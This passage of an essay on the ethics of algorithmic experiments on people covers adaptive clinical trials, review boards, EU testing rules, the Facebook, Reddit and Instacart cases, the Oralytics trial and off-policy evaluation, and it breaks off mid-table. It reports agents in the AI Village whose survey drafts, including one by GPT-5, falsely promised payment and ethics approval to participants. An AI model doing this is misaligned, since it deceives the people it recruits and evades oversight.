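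In a comment printed with Ware's article, the statistician Donald Berry argued that no second trial was needed because the Michigan results and the earlier record of deaths already showed that ECMO worked. He concluded that it was unethical for the Boston doctors to withhold it from anyone. On this view, four infants died because other researchers gave too little weight to evidence that didn't come from a balanced trial.

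Berry was right about ECMO, but the Boston records show why doctors hesitated. In 1982 and 1983, 11 of 13 comparable infants at the two Boston hospitals died on conventional treatment. In the trial, only four of ten did. The difference could be chance with such small numbers, and Ware acknowledges that he and his colleagues chose the 13 by searching for a group with high mortality. Still, anyone relying on the old records would probably have overestimated the benefit of ECMO. A control group protects against this error, but the urn had left almost no infants in the control group.

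Ware also preferred his design, which switched suddenly, over one that changes the odds gradually. A gradual rule can keep assigning an occasional patient to a treatment long after it looks clearly worse. The tenth infant in Michigan still had a 1-in-11 chance of conventional treatment, although all eight infants on ECMO had survived and the one infant treated conventionally had died. An ordinary trial in Boston would have needed just ten infants per group, but Ware rejected it because eight or more of those on conventional treatment might have died.

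In both American trials, researchers asked only the parents of infants assigned to ECMO for consent, reasoning that the other infants were getting the care they would have had anyway. Bartlett and colleagues wanted to spare distraught parents from having to choose and then blaming themselves if their baby died. Ware thought the method was justified but was uneasy about keeping information from the other parents. Companies that test new options on their users often assume, similarly, that anyone who gets the existing version is getting what they would have had anyway.

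### Lost power and drift

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect a real difference. It falls when one group is small, because the smaller group limits how precise the comparison can be. If one treatment works for 25% of patients and another for 35%, a trial with an even split needs 654 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and 327 of them get the worse treatment. A trial that gave nine in ten patients the better treatment from the start would need about 1,680 patients for the same precision, but only 168 would get the worse one.

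An adaptive trial can't give nine in ten patients the better treatment from the start, because nobody knows yet which one it is. It has to begin near even odds, and chance results early on can shift assignment toward the worse treatment. Robertson and colleagues simulated the same two treatments with 200 patients. Thompson sampling had about a 14% chance of assigning over 20 more patients to the worse treatment than to the better one, compared with about 7% for tossing a coin. Sim warns that because adaptive trials tend to need more participants, more people may receive the worse treatment even if the proportion who receive it falls.

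These problems are worst for rules that chase the better result aggressively. In the same simulations, several gentler rules had a 1% chance or less of leaning that far the wrong way. One of them aims to give the better treatment to a share of patients equal to

√p₁ / (√p₀ + √p₁)

where p₁ and p₀ are the success rates of the better and worse treatments. For 35% and 25%, this is 54%. Such a rule can be as powerful as an even split, but it doesn't spare many people.

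Maximizing power alone can harm participants. If routine A helps 60% of customers and routine B helps 80%, the most powerful split gives 55% of customers A, the worse routine, because A's results vary more and measuring its success rate as precisely as B's takes more customers.

Change over time causes a different problem. Suppose A and B each help 50% of customers in winter and 70% in spring. The agent splits the first 100 customers evenly in winter. Then, misled by a lucky streak for B, it gives B to 80 of the next 100 in spring. Even without counting the lucky streak, B will have 81 successes out of 130, or 62%, while A will have 39 out of 70, or 56%. B looks better only because a larger share of its customers came in spring.

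Robertson and colleagues report simulations of this with 100 patients and two equally good treatments. When the success rate rose by 24 percentage points over the trial, one aggressive rule's false positive rate went from 5% to almost 25%, while the gentle rule's stayed just above 5%. Statisticians can correct for drift by comparing only people who joined at about the same time, but this reduces statistical power, especially once few people are getting the treatment that seems worse. The risk is large for a company whose customers change with holidays and advertising campaigns.

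### Who bears the burden

The first people in an adaptive trial get little or no benefit from its adaptive design, since there are no results yet to shift the odds toward the better treatment. Sim discusses whether this is fair. One defense is that people can wait and join later, when the odds are better, but somebody has to join early to produce the results, and the sickest patients can't wait. Another defense is that medicine always treats future patients better than current ones. Sim replies that researchers decide how a trial will treat its first participants, whereas nobody decides when people fall ill.

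Late participants have a different complaint, which is that a few of them, by chance, still get a treatment that most of the evidence is against. More people may get that treatment in a trial with fixed odds, but nobody knowingly gives it to them unless someone is looking at the results.

The order in which results and new participants arrive matters more for an agent than for a hospital. In the Michigan trial, doctors knew what had happened to each infant before the next one entered. The support agent advises 10,000 customers a day and needs a week to see whether a routine works, so 70,000 people will have been assigned at even odds before the first result arrives, too early for adaptation to spare any of them. The company would do better to start with a few hundred customers and wait for their results.

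The burden can also fall unevenly on different groups. Suppose routine A helps 60% of people, and routine C helps 80% but is only possible for those with regular working hours. The agent needs to test a new routine, B, which in fact helps 50%. On average, a shift worker loses 0.10 of a good night per test, and someone with regular hours loses 0.30. An agent that minimizes the total loss will therefore run every test on shift workers, who already sleep worse. If it needs 450 tests, shift workers lose 45 good nights and the others lose none. Splitting the tests evenly between the two groups doubles the total loss to 90, about 68 of which fall on people with regular hours.

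Jackie Baek and Vivek Farias proved that this pattern is general. Policies that minimize total regret place the burden on the most disadvantaged group whenever possible, and Baek and Farias propose sharing it by a rule from bargaining theory. Their proposal seems most attractive when both groups would use B if it turned out well. If B could never beat C, only shift workers could gain from the tests, so it would be reasonable for them to do most of the testing.

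### Is it ethical to shift the odds?

Sim reports that the statistician Richard Royall thought shifting the odds didn't go far enough. If the evidence is strong enough to require a lower chance of B, Royall argued, a doctor who puts her patient first must give A for certain. Hey (2019) argues in *Adaptive trials, efficiency, and ethics* that as long as experts are uncertain which treatment is better, there is no reason to think a patient gains by getting one rather than the other. So researchers shouldn't advertise shifting odds as an advantage to participants, though the design may help the research system as a whole.

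Hey is right about the advertising, because patients already tend to think that a trial will choose the best treatment for them. But the rest of the argument seems too strong. Evidence can be too weak to change an expert's recommendation and still make one treatment slightly more likely to be better. A patient with nothing else to go on would sensibly take the 63% chance over the 37% one, and on average she would gain a little by it.

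The dispute continued in the journal *Clinical Trials*, where Baas, Pin and colleagues (2026) argued in *Adaptive versus fixed designs in confirmatory clinical trials* that no design should be the default. Researchers have to guess many things before a trial starts, including how much patients' results will vary. If they underestimate that variation, a fixed trial will enroll too few people to answer its question, and those people will have taken risks for nothing. In an adaptive trial, they can check the estimate partway through and recruit more people. But adaptive trials are more complicated, and researchers who see early results may influence the rest of the trial. Baas and colleagues therefore want researchers to justify their choice of design by the uncertainties of the particular trial.

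Eglovitch (2026), in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*, reports drug companies' complaint that a draft international guideline seems to require more effort to justify adaptive designs than ordinary ones.

Three statisticians responded to the article, and Baas and colleagues describe their objections in the rejoinder. Colin Begg called response-adaptive randomization "explicitly unethical". He also thought the comparison with fixed trials was a straw man, because so many trials already have planned points at which they can stop early. Stephen Senn distinguished designs that change the odds of assignment from those that don't. Janet Wittes wanted to define "adaptive" more narrowly, and worried about how much complexity these designs would add for the committees that monitor trials.

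Baas and colleagues answer Begg's straw-man charge by citing a review that found planned early stopping in only 74 of 54,752 registered trials. But another review found that 576 of 1,772 trials published in leading journals before 2005, about a third, had used interim analyses or a monitoring committee. Begg may therefore be right about the large trials that doctors pay most attention to.

The rejoinder answers the ethical charge with London's argument from the last section, that uneven odds are acceptable if a reasonable minority of experts would recommend each treatment. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks only 50:50 odds are fair, but it doesn't fully answer Royall, who objected to changing the odds for the participants' sake without giving them all the better treatment. London's own answer, as Sim describes it, is that the odds should follow the share of well-informed experts who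 would favor each treatment as results come in. A patient in the trial would then have the same chance of getting each treatment as one who picked a doctor at random. That is coherent, but Thompson sampling's odds instead follow the probability that a treatment is better, and they can reach 90% after three customers, when no expert would have changed her mind.

### When to stop

A stopping rule can spare more people than shifting odds, because everyone can have the better treatment once the trial ends. But it's easy to stop too soon. Suppose researchers treat infants in pairs, one with each treatment, and count only the pairs in which one infant lives and the other dies. If the treatments are equally good, each of these pairs is as likely to favor one as the other. The researchers might decide to stop as soon as ECMO's lead is so large that luck would produce it less than 5% of the time.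 But if they check after every pair, they have many chances to be misled by luck, and over 13 pairs they would wrongly declare ECMO better about 8% of the time.

Ware gives an example of a boundary that allows for this. With a maximum of 13 pairs, the researchers stop for ECMO only if it wins the first six, or ten of the first 11. If the treatments are equally good, the chance of the first is 1 in 64, and the second adds 6 in 2,048, for a total of about 1.9%. But the researchers may have to continue when one treatment looks much better. If ECMO won the first five pairs and lost the sixth, it would need five more wins in a row for them to stop in its favor.

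The Michigan trial also had a stopping rule, but the rule was designed to choose a treatment, not to test whether the two treatments really differed. If ECMO had been no better than conventional treatment, the rule would still have chosen it half the time.

The people running a trial shouldn't be the ones who look at the results to apply a rule like this, because if they know which treatment is ahead, they may recruit or care for patients differently. Researchers therefore often give the job to a data monitoring committee, an independent group that sees the interim results and can recommend stopping. Hamasaki and Evans (2023) name the Coronary Drug Project, which compared five drug treatments with a placebo in men who had had heart attacks, as one of the first trials to have such a committee.

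Ware and his colleagues decided that their trial was too small to need such a group, though he later thought that outsiders might have given valuable advice. The trial also shows how hard it is to keep results from the people treating patients. Nobody told the doctors straight away that randomization had ended, but they soon noticed that every infant was getting ECMO.

A committee can also respond to dangers that nobody planned for, as Begg pointed out. He thought trials would always need its "enlightened judgment". Baas and colleagues agree that a committee should respond to such dangers, but they don't want it to overrule a planned change of odds without a safety reason, because that would make the error rates impossible to calculate.

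### Bandits without a protocol

A company that runs Thompson sampling on its users has borrowed one part of an adaptive trial and usually left out the rest.

The first omission is a fixed protocol. In a trial, researchers write down in advance which treatments they will compare, what counts as success, how the odds of getting each treatment will change and how they will analyze the results. Baas and colleagues count a design as adaptive only if all of this is settled beforehand, and call anything else an ad hoc alteration. A bandit algorithm's code fixes how the odds change, but its developers can add an option or redefine success whenever they like, and an agent that writes its own advice can add options without asking them. A learning algorithm can still run under a protocol, as one did in the Oralytics trial of toothbrushing messages.

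Thompson sampling also has no built-in stopping point. With data from 450 customers on each routine, it still gives B to about 12 of the next day's 10,000 customers. The case for this is reasonable if B is a film recommendation, because tastes change and B might become popular, but it is much weaker if B makes people dangerously tired. A developer could set a point at which the agent drops B altogether, and test it again later if there is reason to think things have changed.

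Finally, nobody independent is monitoring the results. The company sees them and profits from them, and its dashboard probably shows the number the algorithm is maximizing. If that number is the share of customers who sleep well, the dashboard won't show that a few of those who slept badly crashed their cars. A committee that met once a month would be too slow, because the agent could have given B to 150,000 people before it met. The committee could instead choose a boundary in advance and have separate software enforce it.

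Ware's example could serve as a model. If A and B are equally safe and each goes to half of the customers, the first six accident reports will all come from B's customers only once in 64 times, so six in a row would be a good reason to suspend B. But once the agent has shifted the odds so that nine in ten customers get B, the same thing will happen by chance more than half the time. The company therefore has to record the odds in effect when each customer was advised, and whoever sets the boundary has to know them.

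## Who reviews experiments that an AI system runs on people?

A data monitoring committee starts work only once a trial produces results. In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) must approve most medical trials long before then. The IRB, often based at a university or hospital, reads the researchers' plan and can approve it, demand changes or reject it. It must have at least five members, including someone who isn't a scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. The sleep-watch company has no such board, and American law almost certainly doesn't require one.

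### The Belmont principles

In 1974 Congress created a commission to identify the ethical principles behind research on people. Its 1979 Belmont Report, which the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has put online as *Read the Belmont Report*, sets out the three principles that Bird and colleagues later applied to autonomous experiments: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. In practice, respect for persons leads to informed consent and to extra protection for people who are less able to decide for themselves, such as young children. Beneficence leads to an assessment of risks and benefits. Justice, which concerns who receives the benefits of research and who bears its burdens, leads to rules about whom researchers may recruit.

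The commission thought researchers couldn't escape the problem by refusing to take risks, because even avoiding harm requires learning what is harmful, and people may be in danger while researchers find out.

The commission also distinguished research from ordinary practice to decide which activities need review, much as Miller and Brody later did. It defined research as activity meant to test a hypothesis and reach conclusions that apply more widely. Trying something new isn't research by itself, though the commission wanted doctors to study radically new procedures formally at an early stage. Generally, it wanted a board to review any activity with an element of research.

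By that rule, a board should review the bedtime trial, even though every customer in it also gets advice. But the rule may be too broad for agents, because an agent that notes which replies solved customers' problems and consults its notes the next day is drawing wider conclusions all the time.

### What the Common Rule covers

The Belmont principles underlie a federal regulation that about twenty departments and agencies share, which is why it is called the Common Rule. HHS's *Unofficial Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines research as a systematic investigation designed to "develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge." A human subject is a living person about whom an investigator obtains information through intervention or interaction, or by using private information that identifies her. Intervention includes changing her surroundings for research purposes, so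 rearranging a web page could count.

Most surveys and interviews are exempt if nobody could identify the participants from the records or if their answers couldn't harm them. Brief, harmless experiments on adults, such as the rule's example of solving puzzles in a noisy room, can also be exempt if the participants agree beforehand. This exemption doesn't allow deception unless participants have agreed to take part knowing that researchers may mislead them.

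In other studies, researchers normally need informed consent. They have to tell people that they are taking part in research, what it is for, how long it will last, what the risks are, and that they can leave at any time without penalty. A board can waive consent, but only if it finds that:

- the study involves no more than minimal risk;
- the researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver;
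- they could not practicably do it with anonymous data, if they plan to use identifiable data;
- the waiver will not harm the participants' rights or welfare; and
- participants will get more information afterwards, whenever that is appropriate.

Minimal risk means the harm or discomfort researchers expect is no greater than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or routine examinations. This definition works well for a study of 200 people, but it limits only the risk to each participant, not the total harm. Suppose a new bedtime routine gives each customer an extra 1-in-100,000 chance of a car accident the next day. That is probably within everyday risk, but if the agent tries the routine on a million customers, it will cause about ten accidents. Like equipoise, the definition also leaves out how many other tests the same customer is in.

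The Common Rule doesn't cover most company experiments. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) limits it to research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or regulates. A drug company needs a review board's approval to test a new pill because the Food and Drug Administration regulates the trial, but a company that tests web pages or bedtime advice at its own expense usually doesn't need approval. The rule also protects only people, so it wouldn't apply to an agent scanning another company's server, though network researchers have their own ethics rules.

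Even if it received federal funding, the sleep-watch company could argue that it only wants to improve its own service and isn't seeking generalizable knowledge. If that argument works, a company is less likely to need a review when it keeps its findings to itself, which seems backwards.

The rule also assumes there is an investigator, "whether professional or student." If the agent thought of the test itself, the company is probably responsible, since it put the agent to work. But the company can't submit a study to a board if none of its employees know the study exists.

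### Europe's rules on testing AI

The European Union's AI Act has rules on consent for a different kind of experiment, in which a company developing a high-risk AI system tests it on people in real-world conditions before putting it on the market. High-risk systems include those for education, employment and critical infrastructure, according to WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024). Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 61*, people must freely give their informed consent before the test, and the company has to explain the test's purpose, its expected length and any inconvenience. People can refuse, or withdraw at any time without giving a reason.

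The company must also submit a testing plan to a national authority. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the plan normally counts as approved. A test can last up to six months and can be extended once by the same length. People must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the postponement of the duties on high-risk systems as the most consequential change. But the EU kept the consent rule for tests and allowed more kinds of testing. Under the text published by the Council of the European Union (2026), companies can now also test high-risk AI in products such as medical devices. For another group of products, which includes cars and aircraft, each country may choose whether to allow tests. A country that allows them must require a testing plan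 and most of the same safeguards, including consent. It doesn't have to require that people be able to reverse the system's decisions, perhaps because a car's movements can't be undone. The wider testing rules began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

These rules cover tests that companies run on AI systems, not tests that AI systems run on people. Before launch, a company testing an agent that interviews job applicants needs the consent of every applicant in the test. After launch, the testing rules no longer apply, even if the agent asks applicants different questions to see which work best. The sleep-watch company's agent probably isn't high-risk in the first place. The Act also doesn't apply to AI systems developed solely for scientific research, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI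 Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

The EU's reason for requiring consent would also apply to experiments run by agents. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 141* refers to the consequences that testing may have for individuals, and an applicant who loses a job because of an odd question is no better off if the agent chose the question itself. Data protection and consumer law still apply to such an agent, but they don't provide for review by an ethics board.

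### A news feed and a debating forum

In January 2012 Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their news feeds for a week. Its software hid some posts with positive words in one group's feeds and some posts with negative words in another's. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in 2014. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones, and people who saw fewer negative posts did the opposite. Kramer, who worked at Facebook, later described the effect as about one fewer emotional word in every thousand.

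Facebook didn't tell these people about the experiment. The researchers treated acceptance of the company's data policy as informed consent. Two of them had worked on the study at Cornell University, but Cornell's board decided it didn't need to review the project, because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. After a public outcry, the journal published a statement of concern about the lack of consent. The journal also acknowledged that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule.

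A board might well have approved the study. The risk to each person was probably small, and telling people beforehand could have spoiled the results, so the board could have waived consent. In return, it could have required Facebook to exclude children and to tell everyone else afterwards. Facebook's defenders could also argue that its software already chose which posts people saw, and that untested changes to it reached everybody. This is a good argument for running the experiment, but not for keeping it secret once it was over. The effect was also less trivial than it sounds, since the researchers calculated that even a tiny effect, across all of Facebook, would change hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

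Later in 2014, Facebook announced an internal review panel of research, engineering, legal, privacy and policy staff, so nobody on the panel had the job of representing users.

Unlike Facebook, the University of Zurich had an ethics committee review its experiment beforehand. Between November 2024 and March 2025, its researchers posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. Some accounts posed as people with relevant experience, including a rape victim and a trauma counselor. For some comments, another model guessed the reader's age, gender, ethnicity and politics from their earlier posts, so that the argument could appeal to that person. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the comments changed people's minds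 three to six times as often as human comments did.

The committee had warned that the study would be exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to inform participants as fully as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but the advice wasn't binding and the researchers ignored much of it. According to the forum's moderators, the researchers also switched from arguments based on general values to personalized arguments without consulting the committee again. The moderators revealed the experiment to members in April 2025, and the researchers agreed not to publish.

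The researchers said they had read every comment before posting it, to make sure it wasn't harmful. So humans did review each of the system's actions, but those reviewers wanted the experiment to succeed. In their instructions to one model, the researchers also falsely claimed that the Reddit users had given informed consent. Developers train models to refuse some unethical requests, but a model can't easily do that when the people making the request lie to it.

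### Five prices for a dozen eggs

Automated experiments on shoppers get even less scrutiny. In December 2025, Consumer Reports and two other American organizations published an investigation of Instacart, a grocery delivery company, in which 437 volunteers in four cities put the same items into their online baskets at the same time. About three quarters of the items had more than one price, and the highest price for an item was up to 23% above the lowest. At one Safeway store in Washington, a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper.

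Retailers were using Instacart's software to test how shoppers responded to different prices. Instacart said the tests were random and didn't use shoppers' personal data. It ended the tests later that month.

Shoppers at the same store reasonably expect the same price, and they had no way to notice that they were getting different ones. An extra 80 cents for eggs is a small harm, though, and supermarkets have long charged different prices in different branches. Someone who would happily pay any of the five prices might think that a random choice among them is harmless. The benefits went mostly to the retailers, who were learning how much they could charge. Under the Belmont principle of justice, it matters that the people who paid for the experiment were the least likely to gain from it.

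No ethics board had to approve the retailers' tests, because the government wasn't funding them and the retailers wanted to learn about their own customers rather than add to science. A reviewer could have found out about the experiment by asking, but outsiders needed hundreds of volunteers shopping at the same moment to discover it.

### The agents that forgot the experiment

People designed the experiments on Facebook, Reddit and Instacart, but in 2025 a group of AI agents designed one themselves in the AI Village, a public demonstration in which agents with computers, internet access and a group chat pursue a shared goal. Tekofsky's *Research Robots* describes the project, in which six models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had two weeks to design, run and write up an experiment on human subjects.

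The agents decided to study how much people trust recommendations from AI. According to AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment*, an AI-written summary of the project, they planned 18 experimental conditions and calculated that they needed 126 people. They recruited 39, mainly through emails and a Twitter post. The survey asked for the last digit of each person's birth year so that the agents could use it to assign people to conditions, but they never built the assignment step. Everyone took the same survey, so the agents had nothing to compare. Even if the assignment had worked, they would have had only about two people per condition.

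More seriously, earlier versions of the study promised participants money, confidentiality and ethics approval that the agents couldn't provide. GPT-5 also drafted a separate survey that falsely promised payment and an ethics review board, but never sent it. Human staff noticed the promises in the shared plan and asked the agents to reconsider. They also pointed out that the project was public, and the agents then warned participants that anyone could read their answers.

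The participants came to no obvious harm, and the Common Rule might have exempted the final survey even if it had been federally funded, since it asked adults fairly harmless questions. But the staff's intervention mattered, because a participant reading GPT-5's draft couldn't have known that the ethics board it mentioned didn't exist. Surveys by real researchers often mention payment and an ethics board, so GPT-5 had probably seen many examples to imitate.

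Agents are now far better at finishing what they plan, so we shouldn't expect incompetence to limit the next experiment to 39 people. An agent that can recruit 10,000 people can make the same false promises to all of them before anyone reads the chat.

### A toothbrush trial with a protocol

A trial called Oralytics showed that a learning algorithm can experiment on people responsibly. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh et al., 2024) describes the trial, which ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 consenting participants at risk of dental disease. Each participant used a sensor-equipped electric toothbrush and a phone app for 70 days. Twice a day, an hour before the participant usually brushed, the algorithm decided whether to send a message encouraging better brushing, for a total of 140 decisions per person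 and about 11,000 overall.

The algorithm used a form of Thompson sampling, so it sent more messages in situations where they seemed to help. Its decisions depended on the time of day, how well the participant had been brushing, how many messages they had received lately and whether they had opened the app. Every Sunday it updated its estimates with the results from all participants.

The researchers had fixed a lot in advance. The algorithm could only send a message or not send one, and if it sent one, other software picked the text at random from a prepared collection. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, explain how the researchers also defined success. The reward for each decision was

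R = Q − C

where Q measures the quality of the person's brushing and C is a penalty for sending a message when she has already had a lot of them. Without the penalty, the algorithm might have improved tonight's brushing with a message that made her ignore the next ten.

They also limited how confident the algorithm could act. Write x for the estimated benefit of sending a message. The algorithm converted x into a probability with the function

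ρ(x) = L_min + (L_max − L_min) / [1 + c·exp(−b·x)]^k

and then averaged over its uncertainty about x. The constants b, c and k control how quickly the probability rises. However large or small x gets, the result stays between L_min and L_max. If the limits were 20% and 80%, for example, the algorithm would still withhold at least one message in five when it was sure that messages worked. This was mainly to keep the data useful, because researchers can't measure the effect of a message if everyone in some situation gets one. It also meant that some participants missed messages that would probably have helped them, which is acceptable for toothbrushing but might not be for insulin.

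The researchers graded possible faults by how much damage they could do:

| Grade | What it means | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | It harms participants' experience or the scientific value of the data. | Someone gets far too many messages. | Fix it immediately. |
| Yellow | The algorithm can't learn or personalize properly. | Data from the toothbrush doesn't arrive. | Use a fallback and fix the fault soon. |
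| Green | It affects the later analysis. | The algorithm had to restart. | Record when it happened and whom it affected. |

Yellow faults sent an automatic email to the engineers. Because the team had little time to build the system, staff checked by hand each day for too many or too few messages.

The system had several fallbacks. Every morning, the algorithm prepared a schedule of messages for the next 70 days, and the app saved it. If the app later lost contact with the algorithm, it followed the latest saved schedule. If the algorithm couldn't prepare a proper schedule, it gave each message a 50% chance. If new data was missing or garbled, the algorithm stored the data but didn't learn from it.

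The team needed all of these. The algorithm crashed twice, and the app used its saved schedules until engineers restarted it. The algorithm also lost contact with its own database three times, and Trella and colleagues hadn't identified why when they wrote. As more people joined the trial, the algorithm requested data so often that another part of the system stopped responding to its requests. Once, the central software didn't wait long enough for the schedules and sent some participants blank ones. Staff spotted this on a dashboard, and engineers fixed it the next working day.

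A similar trial called MiWaves, which sent messages to 122 young adults to help them use less cannabis, had a more worrying fault. On the first day, the team removed some fraudulent participants without updating the algorithm, so some people got treatments meant for others until the team fixed the problem within a day. The mix-up probably did little harm because the algorithm only chose whether to send a supportive message, but the same fault in a system that chose drug doses could have killed someone.

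Monitoring found no one in either trial getting an unreasonable number of messages. This is encouraging, but the stakes were low, and in Oralytics a team was looking after fewer than 100 people at a time. The trials show that monitoring can catch broken software, but they are weaker evidence that it would catch an algorithm that ran as designed and learned to do something harmful.

### Slow boards and fast agents

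The obvious objection to having review boards vet agents' experiments is that boards are too slow. Suppose the support agent has 10,000 conversations a day and tries something new in one of every hundred. That is 100 experiments a day, or 3,000 a month. A board that spent ten minutes on each would need 500 hours a month, almost all of it for trivial questions about watch straps.

Slow review matters less for the experiments that most need it. Testing a new bedtime routine is not urgent, and a customer who might have an accident because of the routine would probably prefer the company to wait a month. The Common Rule also provides a faster procedure for minor changes to approved studies and for some minimal-risk research. Delay is therefore a good reason to exempt some probes from board review, but not all of them.

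A deeper difficulty is that a board reviews a protocol in advance and assumes that the researchers will follow it. This assumption was already weak in Zurich, where the researchers reportedly changed the kind of argument they were testing. It is weaker for an agent that invents its tests during a conversation. The board can suspend research that causes unexpected serious harm, but the agent may have repeated the harmful action thousands of times before the board hears about it.

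Reviewing single actions instead of protocols can help, since a person who reads a message before an agent sends it may notice something that no protocol mentions. But the Zurich researchers read individual comments and still approved one in which the AI posed as a trauma counselor. A reviewer who looks at one message at a time can also miss a pattern. One question about someone's sleep may be fine, but fifty would make almost anyone anxious.

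Critics also complain that review turns into paperwork. Researchers learn which phrases a board wants, and participants sign long forms without reading them. Facebook's use of its data policy as consent is an extreme example, and the EU's rule that silence means approval could encourage another like it. Language models make this worse because they can write a convincing protocol, risk assessment and consent form in minutes, as GPT-5's survey with its imaginary review board suggests. An agent's application will usually pass if reviewers judge it by how careful it sounds.

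Boards are still useful because, unlike documents alone, they make somebody who doesn't benefit from the study ask what will happen to the people in it. An outsider with the power to stop the Zurich study would probably have improved it a great deal by asking why a chatbot had to pretend to be a rape victim. It is hard to measure how often boards improve studies, because the worst version of a study never takes place if a board has made the researchers change it. But the record is poor where outsiders had no power to refuse, as at Facebook, Zurich and Instacart.

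### Approving a range of actions

Oralytics suggests a way to keep outside review without having someone read thousands of messages. Reviewers can approve a range of actions in advance, and software can then let the agent choose freely within it. Reviewers only have to judge whether the worst thing the agent could do within that range would be acceptable, without predicting what it will learn. In Oralytics, the worst case for a participant was roughly 140 messages about toothbrushing in 70 days, or none at all, which would be disappointing but not dangerous.

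This also makes it easier to get consent. A company can describe the range of possible tests even though its agent hasn't chosen one yet. It could tell customers that they may get one of five bedtime routines, that an agent will choose partly at random, and that they can ask for the standard advice instead. A customer can understand this in a few seconds and know the worst that could happen to her.

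For the sleep-watch company, an approved range might include:

- five routines, each of which some sleep experts recommend;
- no more than one test at a time for each customer, and no more than three a year;
- no tests on people who drive for a living or say that they are pregnant or ill;
- an automatic return to the standard advice if a customer reports a bad reaction; and
- a list of events, such as accidents, that suspend the test until a person has looked at them.

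The company should run these checks in software that the agent can't change. Otherwise the range is only advice, like the Zurich committee's.

The method works best when people can list the options. It is much harder to use with an agent that writes its own messages, because no reviewer can read every sentence it might produce. The company could limit the agent to approved wordings, but it would lose much of what makes a language model useful. Or it could set rules, such as "no medical claims and no false identities," and have a second model check each message. The checker will make mistakes. If 1% of the agent's 10,000 daily messages break the rules and the checker catches 99% of those, one bad message will still reach a customer every day. That may be tolerable if the worst message is a rude one, but not if it tells someone to stop taking her medication. For subjects where one message can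 do serious harm, approved wordings are probably worth the loss of usefulness.

A fixed range also prevents the agent from discovering anything outside it. If routine B is the agent's own unapproved idea, customers who would have slept better with B will never get it. The company can reduce this loss by letting the agent propose additions for people to review while it continues using the approved options. Review would delay new ideas by weeks, which seems reasonable for advice that changes how tired people are. Reviewers could approve harmless additions, like a new greeting, in batches.

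The range should apply to everything the agent does to customers, not only to what it calls an experiment. The distinction between research and practice made sense when a researcher had to write a protocol and recruit volunteers, because she knew which she was doing. An agent can test a routine while giving advice and never record that it was a test. Limiting which routines it may recommend protects the customer whether or not it is running a test, without anyone having to work out what the agent intended.

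Somebody still has to choose the range, and a company's own staff will be tempted to make it too wide. Outside reviewers would help, especially if they could refuse approval. For low-stakes tests, publishing the range might be enough. If Instacart had done this, shoppers could have learned that the price of their eggs might vary by 20% and chosen to buy them elsewhere.

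## Can the same information be had without the experiment?

Even within an approved range of actions, some tests may be unnecessary. If the sleep-watch company's agent could learn from old records which of the five routines works worst, it would have no reason to give that routine to anyone else.

In research ethics, the Common Rule already addresses this. eCFR's *Criteria for IRB approval of research* requires a review board to check that researchers use sound methods that "do not unnecessarily expose subjects to risk" and, where appropriate, rely on procedures that people are already undergoing for their own care. For example, a team that needs blood can take a little extra during a patient's ordinary blood test instead of using a second needle.

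### Replacement, reduction and refinement

Scientists who experiment on animals have a more detailed, three-part version of the rule, from Russell and Burch's *The Principles of Humane Experimental Technique* (1959). Replacement means using something that cannot suffer, such as a cell culture, in place of a conscious animal. Reduction means using fewer animals to get the same amount of information with the same precision. Refinement means making the procedure less distressing for the animals that researchers still use.

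Each of these suggests a question to ask before a probe:

- Could the agent get the answer from a gentler source, such as old records, a published study or a simulation?
- Could it get the answer from fewer people?
- Could it use a milder version of the probe?

The company may be able to test fewer people without making the answer less reliable, because it already knows how its customers slept before the trial. If their sleep before the trial correlates at 0.7 with their sleep during it, adjusting for the earlier data removes 0.7², or 49%, of the random variation. The company then needs only about half as many customers for the same precision.

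The three aims can conflict, though. Suppose the company needs 100 customers to measure how going to bed two hours later affects people. A milder test, with bedtime only one hour later, might halve the effect, and detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. The total sleep lost per night would rise from 200 hours to 400, although each person would lose half as much. The milder test is still better if only severe tiredness causes accidents, but not if every lost hour is equally bad.

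Russell and Burch warned against relying on replacement alone to make experiments more humane, because they expected progress to be gradual and probably never to cover all of experimental biology. An agent has more opportunities for replacement than a biologist had in 1959, since it can search a year of records in seconds and run a simulation in minutes.

### Reusing old records

Off-policy evaluation means estimating how a new way of choosing would perform from records made under an old one. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, recommend it as a first step in areas such as medicine, where live experiments can be costly or unethical. The usual method requires that the old way of choosing was partly random and that somebody recorded the probabilities. The estimate is

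V(new) = (1/n) · Σᵢ [π_new(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π_old(aᵢ | xᵢ)] · rᵢ

where n is the number of records. For each record i, x is what the agent knew about the customer, a is the option she got, and r is the result (1 if she slept well, 0 if not). The fraction is the new probability of giving her that option divided by the old one. If the new policy would choose an option five times as often as the old one did, each result from that option counts five times.

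Suppose the agent used to give everyone routine A with probability 80% and routine B with probability 20%. The company now wants to give B to all shift workers and A to everyone else. It has 1,000 records:

| Customers | Routine | Number | Slept well | Weight | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
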